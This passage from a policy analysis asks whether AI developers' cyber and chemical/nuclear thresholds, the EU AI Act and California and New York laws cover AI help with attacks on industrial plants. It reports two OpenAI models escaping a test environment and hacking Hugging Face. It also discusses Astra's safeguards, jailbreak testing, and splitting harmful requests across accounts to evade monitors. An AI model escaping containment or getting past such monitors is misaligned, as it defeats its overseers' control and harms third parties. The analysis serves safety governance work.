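| Google, April 2026 | Added expected harm from high-impact attacks | No | "Severe scale"; no figure in the threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold in this policy | No | Existential threats or global destabilisation; no figure |
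| Microsoft, as of January 2026 | Help with destructive attacks (High); help exploiting major flaws, or new strategies against hardened targets (Critical) | Critical infrastructure, at High | No figure in the threshold |
| Meta, as of January 2026 | Automated network takeover, exploitation of zero-days, large-scale fraud | No | Widespread economic damage; no figure |
| Amazon, as of January 2026 | Finding new flaws and automating their exploitation | No | No figure in the threshold |
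| xAI, August 2025 | No cyber threshold | Critical infrastructure, in the definition of harm | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion |

### How the wording fits an attack on a plant

The thresholds cover the first step, getting into the network, very well. They also cover the second, reaching the controllers, if a company's systems are taken to include its industrial equipment. None of them refers to understanding the industrial process or getting past a safety system. Only Microsoft's word "destructive" and Google's reference to expected harm cover the physical effect.

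OpenAI's cyber thresholds can cover process knowledge without mentioning it. If someone told a model to wreck a particular plant and it did everything itself, it would need process knowledge to succeed, and the Critical level would apply if the plant was well protected and the strategy was new. The High level might apply sooner, because it covers removing bottlenecks and gives automation only as an example of how a model might do that. Process knowledge has probably been a bottleneck in past attacks, so a model that supplied it to many attackers would arguably qualify.

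OpenAI's own explanation gives this reading some support, since its December 2025 post on cyber resilience mentions industrial intrusions when describing High capability. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company also said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. But the progress OpenAI reported was on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. Those scores show how quickly general hacking skill was improving, but they are weak evidence about industrial intrusions.

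OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework supports a narrower reading. Its lowest cyber tier includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". The 2026 attack on the Israeli food plant used no new hacking method, so a model that had explained the plant's refrigeration to the intruders could have fitted that tier's description.

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the emphasis on automation for a similar reason: AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. Jackson and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested a high rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. That measure would have caught this problem, but OpenAI later removed it for unknown reasons.

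The same post argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company controls access to its model, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything large happens. This is a fair point about fraud and ransomware, which criminals repeat many times, but it is weaker for attacks on plants, where an attacker may only need to succeed once and questions about a cooling system don't look like misuse.

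The word "hardened" is also a poor fit because it leaves out the unpatched controllers in many plants and the exposed PLCs that attackers reached in the United States in 2026. A model that can break into hardened targets can presumably break into these too, so crossing the threshold is a good warning sign. But a model below the threshold may still be able to cause damage by attacking weak targets.

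Using zero-days as a threshold has a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every member treats their discovery as a major threshold marker. Yet Stuxnet used none to reprogram the controllers, and the intruders at the food plant needed only a login. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds focus too much on new capabilities and may overlook how AI changes common techniques. They had phishing in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to industrial attacks, whose later steps have often relied on features that worked as designed.

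The thresholds also measure expertise in a way that suits office networks better than industrial plants. The Frontier Model Forum says its members have converged on two main dangers: models that help people with little cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack on their own. By this standard, someone who has already broken into a refinery's network counts as an expert, even if they know nothing about refining. The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled groups, which could do the most harm. The group behind Triton would be one of these, but it may have lacked an understanding of the industrial process.

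#### What developers test

The Frontier Model Forum treats attacks on infrastructure as a cyber risk. It suggests that developers begin threat modelling with the worst outcomes, and its first example is destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. It then suggests finding the steps that hold attackers back and checking whether a model makes them easier. A developer who applied this method to a chemical plant would soon be checking whether the model helps attackers understand the plant's chemical process.

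The Forum includes physical damage in its cyber domain, but the tests it describes cover only the hacking. It lists five tasks that would indicate whether a model has crossed a threshold: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. Its list of skills that developers commonly test is similar, but adds social engineering and the use of standard hacking tools. Neither list is meant to be complete, but neither includes anything about industrial equipment, and the practice networks the Forum describes imitate those of ordinary companies.

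### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model so highly. It released Astra two days later and published its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

Much of the automated testing was about web browsers. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training, because on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then succeeded with a different one that it recalled. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra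 did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra real targets. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

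Irregular, an outside company, provided further evidence in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. But it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

That last result does not quite fit a rating that requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own tests on a browser and an operating system partly resolve this, although two targets are not many. The tests also show what the company accepts as a critical system in practice. OpenAI's explanation of the rating emphasised finding exploits across many well-protected systems, which is the first of the two routes to Critical. The second route, a complete attack in pursuit of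 a goal, would have been closer to an attack on a plant.

None of the published evidence comes from a test on OT. Irregular describes only a few of its 226 challenges, so the others could include an industrial device, but neither company mentions one. The most relevant result is probably from SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The programs include network protocols and firmware, the built-in software of devices. Astra solved 99.2 per cent when given four attempts at each. The people behind Triton needed this kind of skill to communicate with the safety controllers.

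Browser and operating system exploits would also help an attacker, since both Stuxnet and Triton went through engineers' ordinary computers. The evidence for the rating therefore supports concern about the first two steps of an attack on a plant, but it offers almost no information about the remaining three.

#### Named in the threat model

OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios for Astra, alongside a self-spreading exploit and a huge intrusion into the financial system. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that the cyber domain excludes physical systems.

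For each scenario, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to discover flaws, develop exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. These are good questions about gaining and keeping access, but the list omits what an attacker must then know to cause physical damage, such as which valve to close.

#### What the safeguards would stop

The rating came with substantial safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra in its standard form completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92 per cent for approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Classifiers pick out conversations about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and a second model checks them against a list of threats and blocks the worst answers. OpenAI also recognises that someone could split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several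 accounts, and gives its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk.

But OpenAI measured much of this protection with software exploits as well. When outside testers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, the company used ExploitBench to judge how serious a cyber jailbreak was. Four outside companies found none that met its criteria. This is encouraging evidence that Astra won't easily write exploits for strangers, but ExploitBench might not rate a jailbreak as serious if it only produced good advice on sabotaging a cooling system.

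### Could a model help while staying below the thresholds?

In one version of the test scenario, the person buys a stolen password and uses it to enter the chemical plant's network. They copy the plant's drawings and control programs, then ask a model to explain these files and describe what would happen if the cooling failed. The model does not find software flaws or automate anything.

On the most natural reading, this model could stay below the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. The model might reach Microsoft's High level if its help was meaningful and the plant counted as critical infrastructure. Whether it reached Google's threshold would depend on how much expected harm it added. The model might therefore not stay below every threshold, but each company applies its thresholds only to its own models, so Microsoft's broader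 wording would not apply if the person used another company's model.

OpenAI's current models have already crossed a cyber threshold on other grounds. The company treats even the cheaper versions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. The safeguards for High models target requests for help breaking into a network, so they help a great deal if the person in the test scenario needs a model for that step. They would probably also block someone who pasted in a safety controller's program and asked how to disable it, though OpenAI has published no test of this.

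The protection is weakest against someone who already has access to the system and asks about the physical process, because the classifiers may not flag an ordinary engineering question for a closer check. Blocking all such questions would do more harm than good, since many engineers and students ask them for good reasons.

A model adds little by answering general chemistry questions that textbooks already cover, and such answers shouldn't trigger a threshold by themselves. It can add more by explaining a particular plant's drawings, which textbooks don't cover. A smaller model could perhaps do this well enough to matter while remaining poor at finding zero-days, in which case a threshold based on exploits wouldn't catch this risk. Adding "industrial control systems" to that threshold would change little unless the developer also tested for this kind of help, because the developer couldn't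 otherwise tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

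## Whether chemical and nuclear weapons thresholds cover attacks on plants

The chemical thresholds might cover a model that the cyber thresholds don't, since a toxic release poisons people however the attacker got in. But most of the chemical thresholds apply to models that help someone make, acquire or deploy a weapon. In the test scenario the chemical is already in a tank, so coverage depends on whether a threshold's wording includes releasing it.

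### Making a weapon and using one

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI describes the category in terms of research, skill-building and laboratory work, so this wording doesn't naturally cover someone who opens a chlorine tank, even though that person has, in a sense, created a chemical threat. But the danger OpenAI links to this level is broader than the threshold. It is more frequent biological or chemical terror attacks using known threats, which could include a deliberate release from a plant. The Critical level fits such an attack less well, since it requires either a highly dangerous new threat or a model that can engineer a biological threat without human help.

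OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 defines CBRN risk much more broadly, as enabling "attacks or accidents", and the activities it lists include the release and use of "related weapons or materials". A tank of industrial ammonia is arguably such a material. But the tiers OpenAI uses to judge a model use the older phrase about creating known threats, so the test scenario is probably inside the category but outside its thresholds.

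Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the older document, the Preparedness Framework, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Google's CBRN domain, in version 3.1 of its framework, covers help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, so help with execution alone is enough. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain "reference scenarios" and so adds expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold doesn't list those scenarios. If one of them is an attack on a chemical plant, Google covers the test scenario fully. If they all involve making or spreading an agent, the definition includes the harm but nobody checks for it. The limit on resources fits the beginner in the test scenario but would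 exclude a state group like the one behind Triton.

Anthropic's wording has become narrower. In May 2025 its threshold concerned help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons", so help with deployment alone would have counted. Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, the threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons", so both steps are now required. An intruder who controls a plant's valves has arguably obtained its chemicals, so the test scenario could still qualify, but the case is harder to make. The weapons must also have serious potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic would probably judge that a release that killed a few hundred people falls short of this. Its other weapons threshold covers new agents with consequences at least comparable to those of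 COVID-19, which plainly excludes an industrial accident or anything resembling one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes several companies' thresholds as of May 2025. Amazon's threshold was for a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Microsoft's High level included helping a moderately skilled person "develop and deliver a known CBRN threat". Both require making a weapon and then using it, and the first step has no obvious equivalent in an attack on a plant that already holds the chemical. Meta wrote about small groups succeeding at "complex chemical and biological workflows", which suggests laboratory work.

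### What the tests look for

A broadly worded threshold does little if the tests behind it are narrow. OpenAI's 2026 document still gives priority to biological tests, and the Frontier Model Forum's paper on what its members agree about covers only biology. The Forum lists five abilities that would suggest a model has crossed the threshold: working out ideas for a biological threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping to design the weapon, helping to release it, and doing biological research without supervision.

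That list includes release, but only for biological weapons. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough, since the attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A chemical plant already has the materials and equipment, and a biology test doesn't measure the obstacles an attacker would still face there.

The thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't mention any test on industrial chemicals or reactor controls, though Google's reference scenarios might include one. Apart from that possible exception, a developer could run every test its CBRN threshold calls for and learn almost nothing about the test scenario.

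### The general purpose criterion

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a deliberate release from a plant is arguably a chemical weapon attack, whatever the developers had in mind. Article II defines a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless people intend it for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student simulation of the treaty's governing body, lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity. The treaty's schedules list specific chemicals and mainly determine what inspectors check, but a chemical doesn't have to be on a schedule to be a weapon.

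The drafters needed a rule about purpose because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a United Nations hazard profile, gives the example of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of pen ink and a starting material for mustard agents. A rule about purpose can prohibit using it to make mustard gas without hurting manufacturers, as an outright ban would.

Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The definition applies wherever the chemical was made, including in an ordinary factory, and the chemical can be a weapon without a shell or bomb to carry it. So the ammonia in a fertiliser plant's tank, an industrial product, becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to poison people nearby.

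In The Trench's *Prelude to chemical weapons use?*, the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders applies this reasoning to the Sumykhimprom chemical works in Ukraine. Russian artillery hit the plant in March 2022, and a cloud of ammonia drifted towards a nearby village. Residents had to shelter indoors, and one worker was reportedly injured. Zanders argues that attacking ammonia tanks in order to exploit the gas's toxicity "would amount to CW [chemical weapons] use". He also saw signs of possible intent, because two days before the shelling a Russian general had accused Ukrainian nationalists of mining the plant's ammonia and chlorine stores to poison the region.

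Zanders had taken a similar position on chlorine in Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018). There he counted any release meant to harm or kill a person or animal as chemical weapons use, including an act of terrorism, so his reading doesn't require a war. Both articles are by one specialist and don't amount to a legal consensus. Neither is about hacking, but the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker releases the chemical. If shelling a tank of ammonia can turn it into a weapon, sending a false command to its valve should too.

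### Objections to the weapons label

Most people did not call the Sumy attack a chemical attack. Zanders acknowledges this and explains that ammonia makes a poor weapon because it is lighter than air and disperses quickly. Ukraine's foreign ministry, however, accused Russia of preparing a cover-up for chemical weapon use in Sumy, according to Ukrinform's *Russia preparing information cover-up for chemical weapon use in Sumy*. Ukrainian investigators later named five Russian commanders as suspects under the laws and customs of war and put the leak at 67 tons, according to UNN's *Shelling of a chemical plant in Sumy*. The choice of charge is only weak evidence against calling it a chemical attack, because a war crimes case can include the use of banned weapons.

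A more serious objection is that many attackers don't intend to poison anyone. CISS's *Israel Iran tensions expose a blind spot in global chemical nonproliferation*, from a Pakistani research institute, discusses Israeli strikes on Iranian oil depots and refineries that sent toxic smoke over populated areas. It argues that the law has a gap because the Convention does not cover chemical releases caused by conventional strikes. This fits Zanders's view, since he would count such a strike only if the attacker wanted the smoke to hurt people.

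The same test would exclude much industrial sabotage. The intruders at the Israeli food plant in 2026 released refrigerant while destroying compressors. If they only wanted to wreck the machines, the escaping gas was a by-product and not a weapon, even if it had killed a worker.

Intent is also hard to prove from the physical damage. The IDSA opinion piece *Chemicals, Controls and Cyber* describes explosions at a Chinese aniline plant that killed five workers and polluted a river. Investigators concluded that someone had left a valve open. A hacker could leave the same valve open, and the damage might look identical until someone examined the control system.

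The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon also depends on how the attack kills. A petrochemical explosion can kill with heat and flying metal rather than through chemical action on the body, so an attack on a plant can cause mass casualties without meeting the definition, even when the attacker meant to kill.

It makes more sense to judge whether a released chemical is a weapon by the intent of the person who releases it than by the purpose of the factory that owns it. If the owner's purpose always settled the matter, a thief could use stolen chlorine on a crowd without using a chemical weapon. The factory's lawful purpose, and the fact that it holds a quantity suited to its business, better explain why the stock isn't a weapon beforehand, while the plant is running normally.

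In *Preventing chemical weapon re‑emergence by countering chemical terrorism* (2024), the treaty's own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), mentions AI tools that could help with chemical synthesis, along with drones as a new means of delivery. Both concerns fit the usual case, in which someone makes an agent and carries it to a target. They neither directly support treating a hacked plant as a chemical weapon nor count against it.

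Lawyers can also analyse such attacks without using the weapons treaty. CCDCOE's *Scenario 29*, a case study from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes a hypothetical hack that makes a water facility discharge sewage and industrial waste for three weeks, putting several soldiers in hospital. The study examines the operation under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. This law can cover harm that people wouldn't call chemical warfare, but it wouldn't normally apply to a criminal acting in peacetime.

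The argument for the weapons label is therefore good when an attacker releases a toxic substance to poison people, as in the test scenario, but poor when the attacker aims to stop production, break equipment or cause an explosion.

#### What this means for a developer

A company doesn't have to adopt the treaty's definition in a safety policy, and none of the thresholds quoted above cites it. But if a developer uses the phrase "chemical weapon" without defining it, readers can reasonably give it the legal meaning.

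Purpose is a workable test for a threshold, because the developer can assume a malicious user and ask how much the model would help. It works less well for safeguards on live conversations, because it is rarely clear from a question why the user is asking. Anthropic allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, which could help a chemical company's engineers keep working if the classifiers became stricter.

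### Sabotage of a nuclear plant

A reactor raises the same problem more clearly, because a saboteur could cause a radioactive release without having or trying to build a bomb. OpenAI's secondary list includes the ability to enable "the creation of a radiological threat", and someone who made a reactor leak would arguably have created one.

OpenAI discusses only weapons when it explains why it treats this area differently, pointing out that a working nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help a beginner build a bomb, but they don't apply to sabotage, because a power station already has the fuel and the equipment. The saboteur's main obstacles would be the plant's safety systems, its separation from outside networks and its staff.

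Google's CBRN definition includes nuclear and radiological threats on the same terms as chemical ones, so help with the "execution" of a reactor attack could fall under it. Anthropic's older threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but its current one covers only chemical and biological weapons, so it excludes a reactor attack even on the broadest reading.

International law is more explicit about reactors than about chemical plants. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005, makes it an offence to damage a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material, if the person intends to kill, injure or cause substantial damage. The offence applies whether or not the reactor counts as a weapon. An AI developer could similarly name the sabotage of hazardous facilities in its thresholds.

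### Triton, ZionSiphon and Stuxnet as weapons cases

Triton could have contributed to a toxic release, but nobody outside the group behind it knows whether that was the aim. If the attackers planned to poison workers or neighbours, the general purpose criterion would apply. If they wanted an explosion, it probably wouldn't. If they wanted to hold the capability in reserve, they had not yet given any chemical a new purpose.

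ZionSiphon fits the weapons label much better. Its code was meant to raise the chlorine level at a water plant, and there is no obvious reason to do that except to make the water harmful. If the malware had worked, it would have poisoned people with chlorine that a utility bought to make their water safe. Its developers needed to know how a particular plant controls its dosing pumps. If they had asked a model for help, they would not have needed to ask how to make chlorine, which is the sort of question a weapons test might include.

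Stuxnet falls in the nuclear domain only because of what it targeted. It damaged centrifuges that could have produced material for a bomb. A model that helped with such an attack would have set a nuclear programme back, and a threshold for nuclear weapons development shouldn't count that as progress towards a weapon. But to break a cascade of centrifuges in a controlled way, the attackers had to understand how to run one. A model that could teach this might cross a nuclear threshold because people could also use the knowledge to produce material for a bomb, even though the threshold wouldn't count the sabotage itself.

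### Where the scenario drops out

The table shows the words that matter most for a toxic release from an existing plant.

| Framework and date | Operative words | Closest fit to a plant release | What mainly keeps the test scenario out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "threats" | Interpretation of "create", then biology-first testing |
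| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "attacks or accidents" in the category; "create" in the tiers | "release" and "materials" | Interpretation of the tiers, then biology-first testing |
| Google, April 2026 | "development, preparation, and/or execution" | "execution" | Possibly only the choice of reference scenarios |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "create/obtain and deploy" | "obtain" and "deploy" | Interpretation, and the high bar for damage |
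| Amazon, May 2025 | "produce and deploy" | "deploy" | Wording: it requires production |
| Microsoft, High level, May 2025 | "develop and deliver" | "deliver" | Wording: it requires development |
| Meta, May 2025 | "complex chemical and biological workflows" | None | Wording: it describes technical work with agents |

The general purpose criterion makes the most difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. If an attacker's intention can turn a plant's stock into a weapon, then taking control of the stock looks like obtaining a weapon, and perhaps like creating a threat. Amazon's wording still wouldn't cover the attack, because the attacker hasn't produced anything. The criterion makes little difference to Google's definition, which refers to a threat and not to a weapon.

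The claim that CBRN thresholds exclude attacks on plants is right about the 2025 wording of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, debatable for OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably wrong about Google's definition. But Google's policy deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the policy's capability levels, on the ground that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. That conclusion would be sound for a model whose main strength is explaining a plant's drawings only if the scenarios had included a plant.

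## Whether AI laws cover the same harm

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to deal with certain severe risks, regardless of the developers' own risk thresholds. This comparison assumes that the toxic release in the test scenario kills or seriously injures 200 people. The EU's definitions are probably broad enough to include it. The two American laws cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a person directs the attack, they apply only if the model's assistance counts as help with a chemical weapon.

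### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that carry a "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

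The first examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* are major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety, which fit both a toxic release and a blackout. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. The recital then lists more specific dangers, with separate entries for CBRN, offensive cyber capabilities, and "interaction and tool use". The entry on interaction and tool use gives the example of a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure.

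EU legislators listed interference with infrastructure separately from hacking and weapons. But that entry is about models that act through tools, so it describes an agent operating a plant's controllers much better than a chatbot explaining the plant's drawings to an intruder. Whether the law covers the chatbot depends on the broader opening words about major accidents.

A developer could still object that the risk isn't systemic. If a two-year-old model explains the drawings nearly as well as the newest one, the danger isn't really specific to the most advanced capabilities. An attack on one plant also doesn't spread at scale, although a model that could help hundreds of attackers arguably creates a risk that does spread that way.

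The EU amended the Act in July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including AI used in critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027. Those rules mainly concern AI that operators install in their own facilities, so the delay makes little difference to harm caused by an outsider using a chatbot.

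### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The CBRN definition covers enabling "attacks or accidents" and includes help with the release or use of "related weapons or materials". OpenAI's compliance document uses the same phrases. A gas release is a chemical attack if the attacker wants to poison people, and arguably a chemical accident if the attacker only wants to stop production. The attacker's intention therefore matters much less under this definition than under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

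Two rules favour reading the definition broadly, rather than limiting "materials" to weapons ingredients and "accidents" to laboratory mishaps. Under the Code's glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum. When in doubt, signatories must also interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of how likely and how severe the harm is.

The definition of cyber offence mentions critical infrastructure, but it refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The intruders at the Israeli food plant in 2026 used valid login details at a single site, so their attack may not have been large-scale or sophisticated. But the definition also includes help that significantly increases the impact of a cyber operation, and process knowledge can have that effect. The definition applies whether a person or the model is in charge.

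Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four, drawing on examples such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. They write scenarios for each risk they identify and test the model with evaluators who know the field. But the Code largely lets them choose the scenarios. A developer could write its CBRN scenarios about pathogens and nerve agents and never test what the model knows about chemical plants, a weakness Google's framework shares.

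### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. SB 53 became law in September 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, following an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

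The definition, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

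- provide expert-level assistance in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The 200 casualties satisfy the first part. But the person in the test scenario chooses the target and directs the model, so the cyberattack clause doesn't apply on an ordinary reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the clause as covering only attacks without meaningful human intervention.

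This result is odd because the human oversight comes from a criminal. But the clause also covers intervention and supervision, and someone who directs every step of an attack is plainly supervising it, even if one could argue that oversight is only meaningful when it restrains the model. SB 53's opening findings include concern about "malicious uses", including AI-enabled hacking, which suggests that California's legislators had human attackers in mind too. A court could use those findings to interpret an unclear phrase, but they are a weak basis for ignoring a condition in the definition. New York's findings don't mention hacking.

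Some attacks will be harder to classify. Someone might tell an agent to damage a plant, then leave the agent to work overnight. Neither law defines how much supervision counts as meaningful, and the cyberattack clause could well apply. These laws cover an attack better when the model carries out more of it alone, and they are weakest when a beginner asks a chatbot for explanations and does the rest by hand.

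#### Help with a chemical weapon

The weapon clause could also cover this harm. It refers to the creation "or" release of a weapon, so the attacker doesn't need to have made anything. This makes the clause broader than Anthropic's current threshold.

SB 53 doesn't define "chemical weapon." If a court followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, ammonia from a plant's tank would qualify once someone released it to poison people. California's Penal Code supports this reading because its provisions on weapons of mass destruction include the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon, although that definition doesn't govern SB 53.

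The test scenario therefore probably fits the weapon clause if the attacker intends to poison people, but not if the gas is a by-product of sabotage, even with the same 200 casualties.

Both laws also exclude information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion covers textbook answers about ammonia or refrigeration, but it shouldn't cover an explanation of a particular plant's stolen drawings.

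#### The bill that named infrastructure

California nearly enacted a broader law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have applied whether a model carried out the attack itself or gave a person precise instructions for it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

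Even SB 1047 might not have covered some help with process knowledge. For example, an explanation of how a reactor's cooling works may not count as precise instructions for a cyberattack. The bill's final category, for other grave harms of comparable severity, might have covered such help.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

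### Changing the attacker and the harm

The table shows how each text applies to the test scenario and two variations. In the first variation, an agent carries out the attack without human supervision. In the second, a person still directs the attack, but it causes a blackout.

| Text | Minimum harm | Person directs a toxic release | Agent causes a toxic release | Person directs a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
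| AI Act, recital 110 | No figure | Probably, as a major accident | Probably, also through the entry on tool use | Probably, as disruption of a critical sector |
| Code of Practice | No figure | Yes on the broader reading of CBRN; perhaps cyber offence | Same, plus loss of control if nobody ordered the attack | Yes if the attack is large and sophisticated; otherwise perhaps as a further risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Only if the chemical counts as a weapon | Yes, as a cyberattack | No |
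| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack | Yes, given precise instructions and a plant that counts as critical infrastructure; perhaps also as a weapon | Yes, if the plant counts as critical infrastructure; perhaps under other clauses | Yes, given precise instructions |

The blackout is the clearest example of a harm that the American laws miss. It would fall outside the definition even if hundreds of people died, because it involves no weapon, a person directs it, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. This is true even if the model was jailbroken, since the user, not the model, has evaded the developer.

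A blackout could meet the cyberattack clause if an AI agent directed the attack and it caused enough harm. The 2015 power cut in Ukraine probably caused far too little harm to qualify. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which may not count as damage to property. The RAISE Act also excludes falls in share prices.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The models had acted without permission and broken into another company's systems, which looks close to the conduct the law describes, so the harm was presumably below the law's minimum.

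Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or testing. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover an agent that copied a plant's control programs, but it might not cover one that opened a circuit breaker without taking any data.

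### What developers have to do

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework, explain how they set thresholds and apply safeguards for catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The RAISE Act has nearly the same requirements. Because these requirements depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, neither law requires a threshold for blackouts that people cause with a model's help. A company can add one voluntarily, but it is debatable whether the state could then enforce it, since the laws define a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

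Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough when a model is out of control or someone has stolen it. A developer might therefore have to report a runaway agent that injured one worker, but not a person's use of its model to cause a blackout that killed 200 people.

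The fines are fairly small for companies of this size. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as the European Commission's *Recital 115* explains. The Code sets the deadlines for its signatories:

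- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
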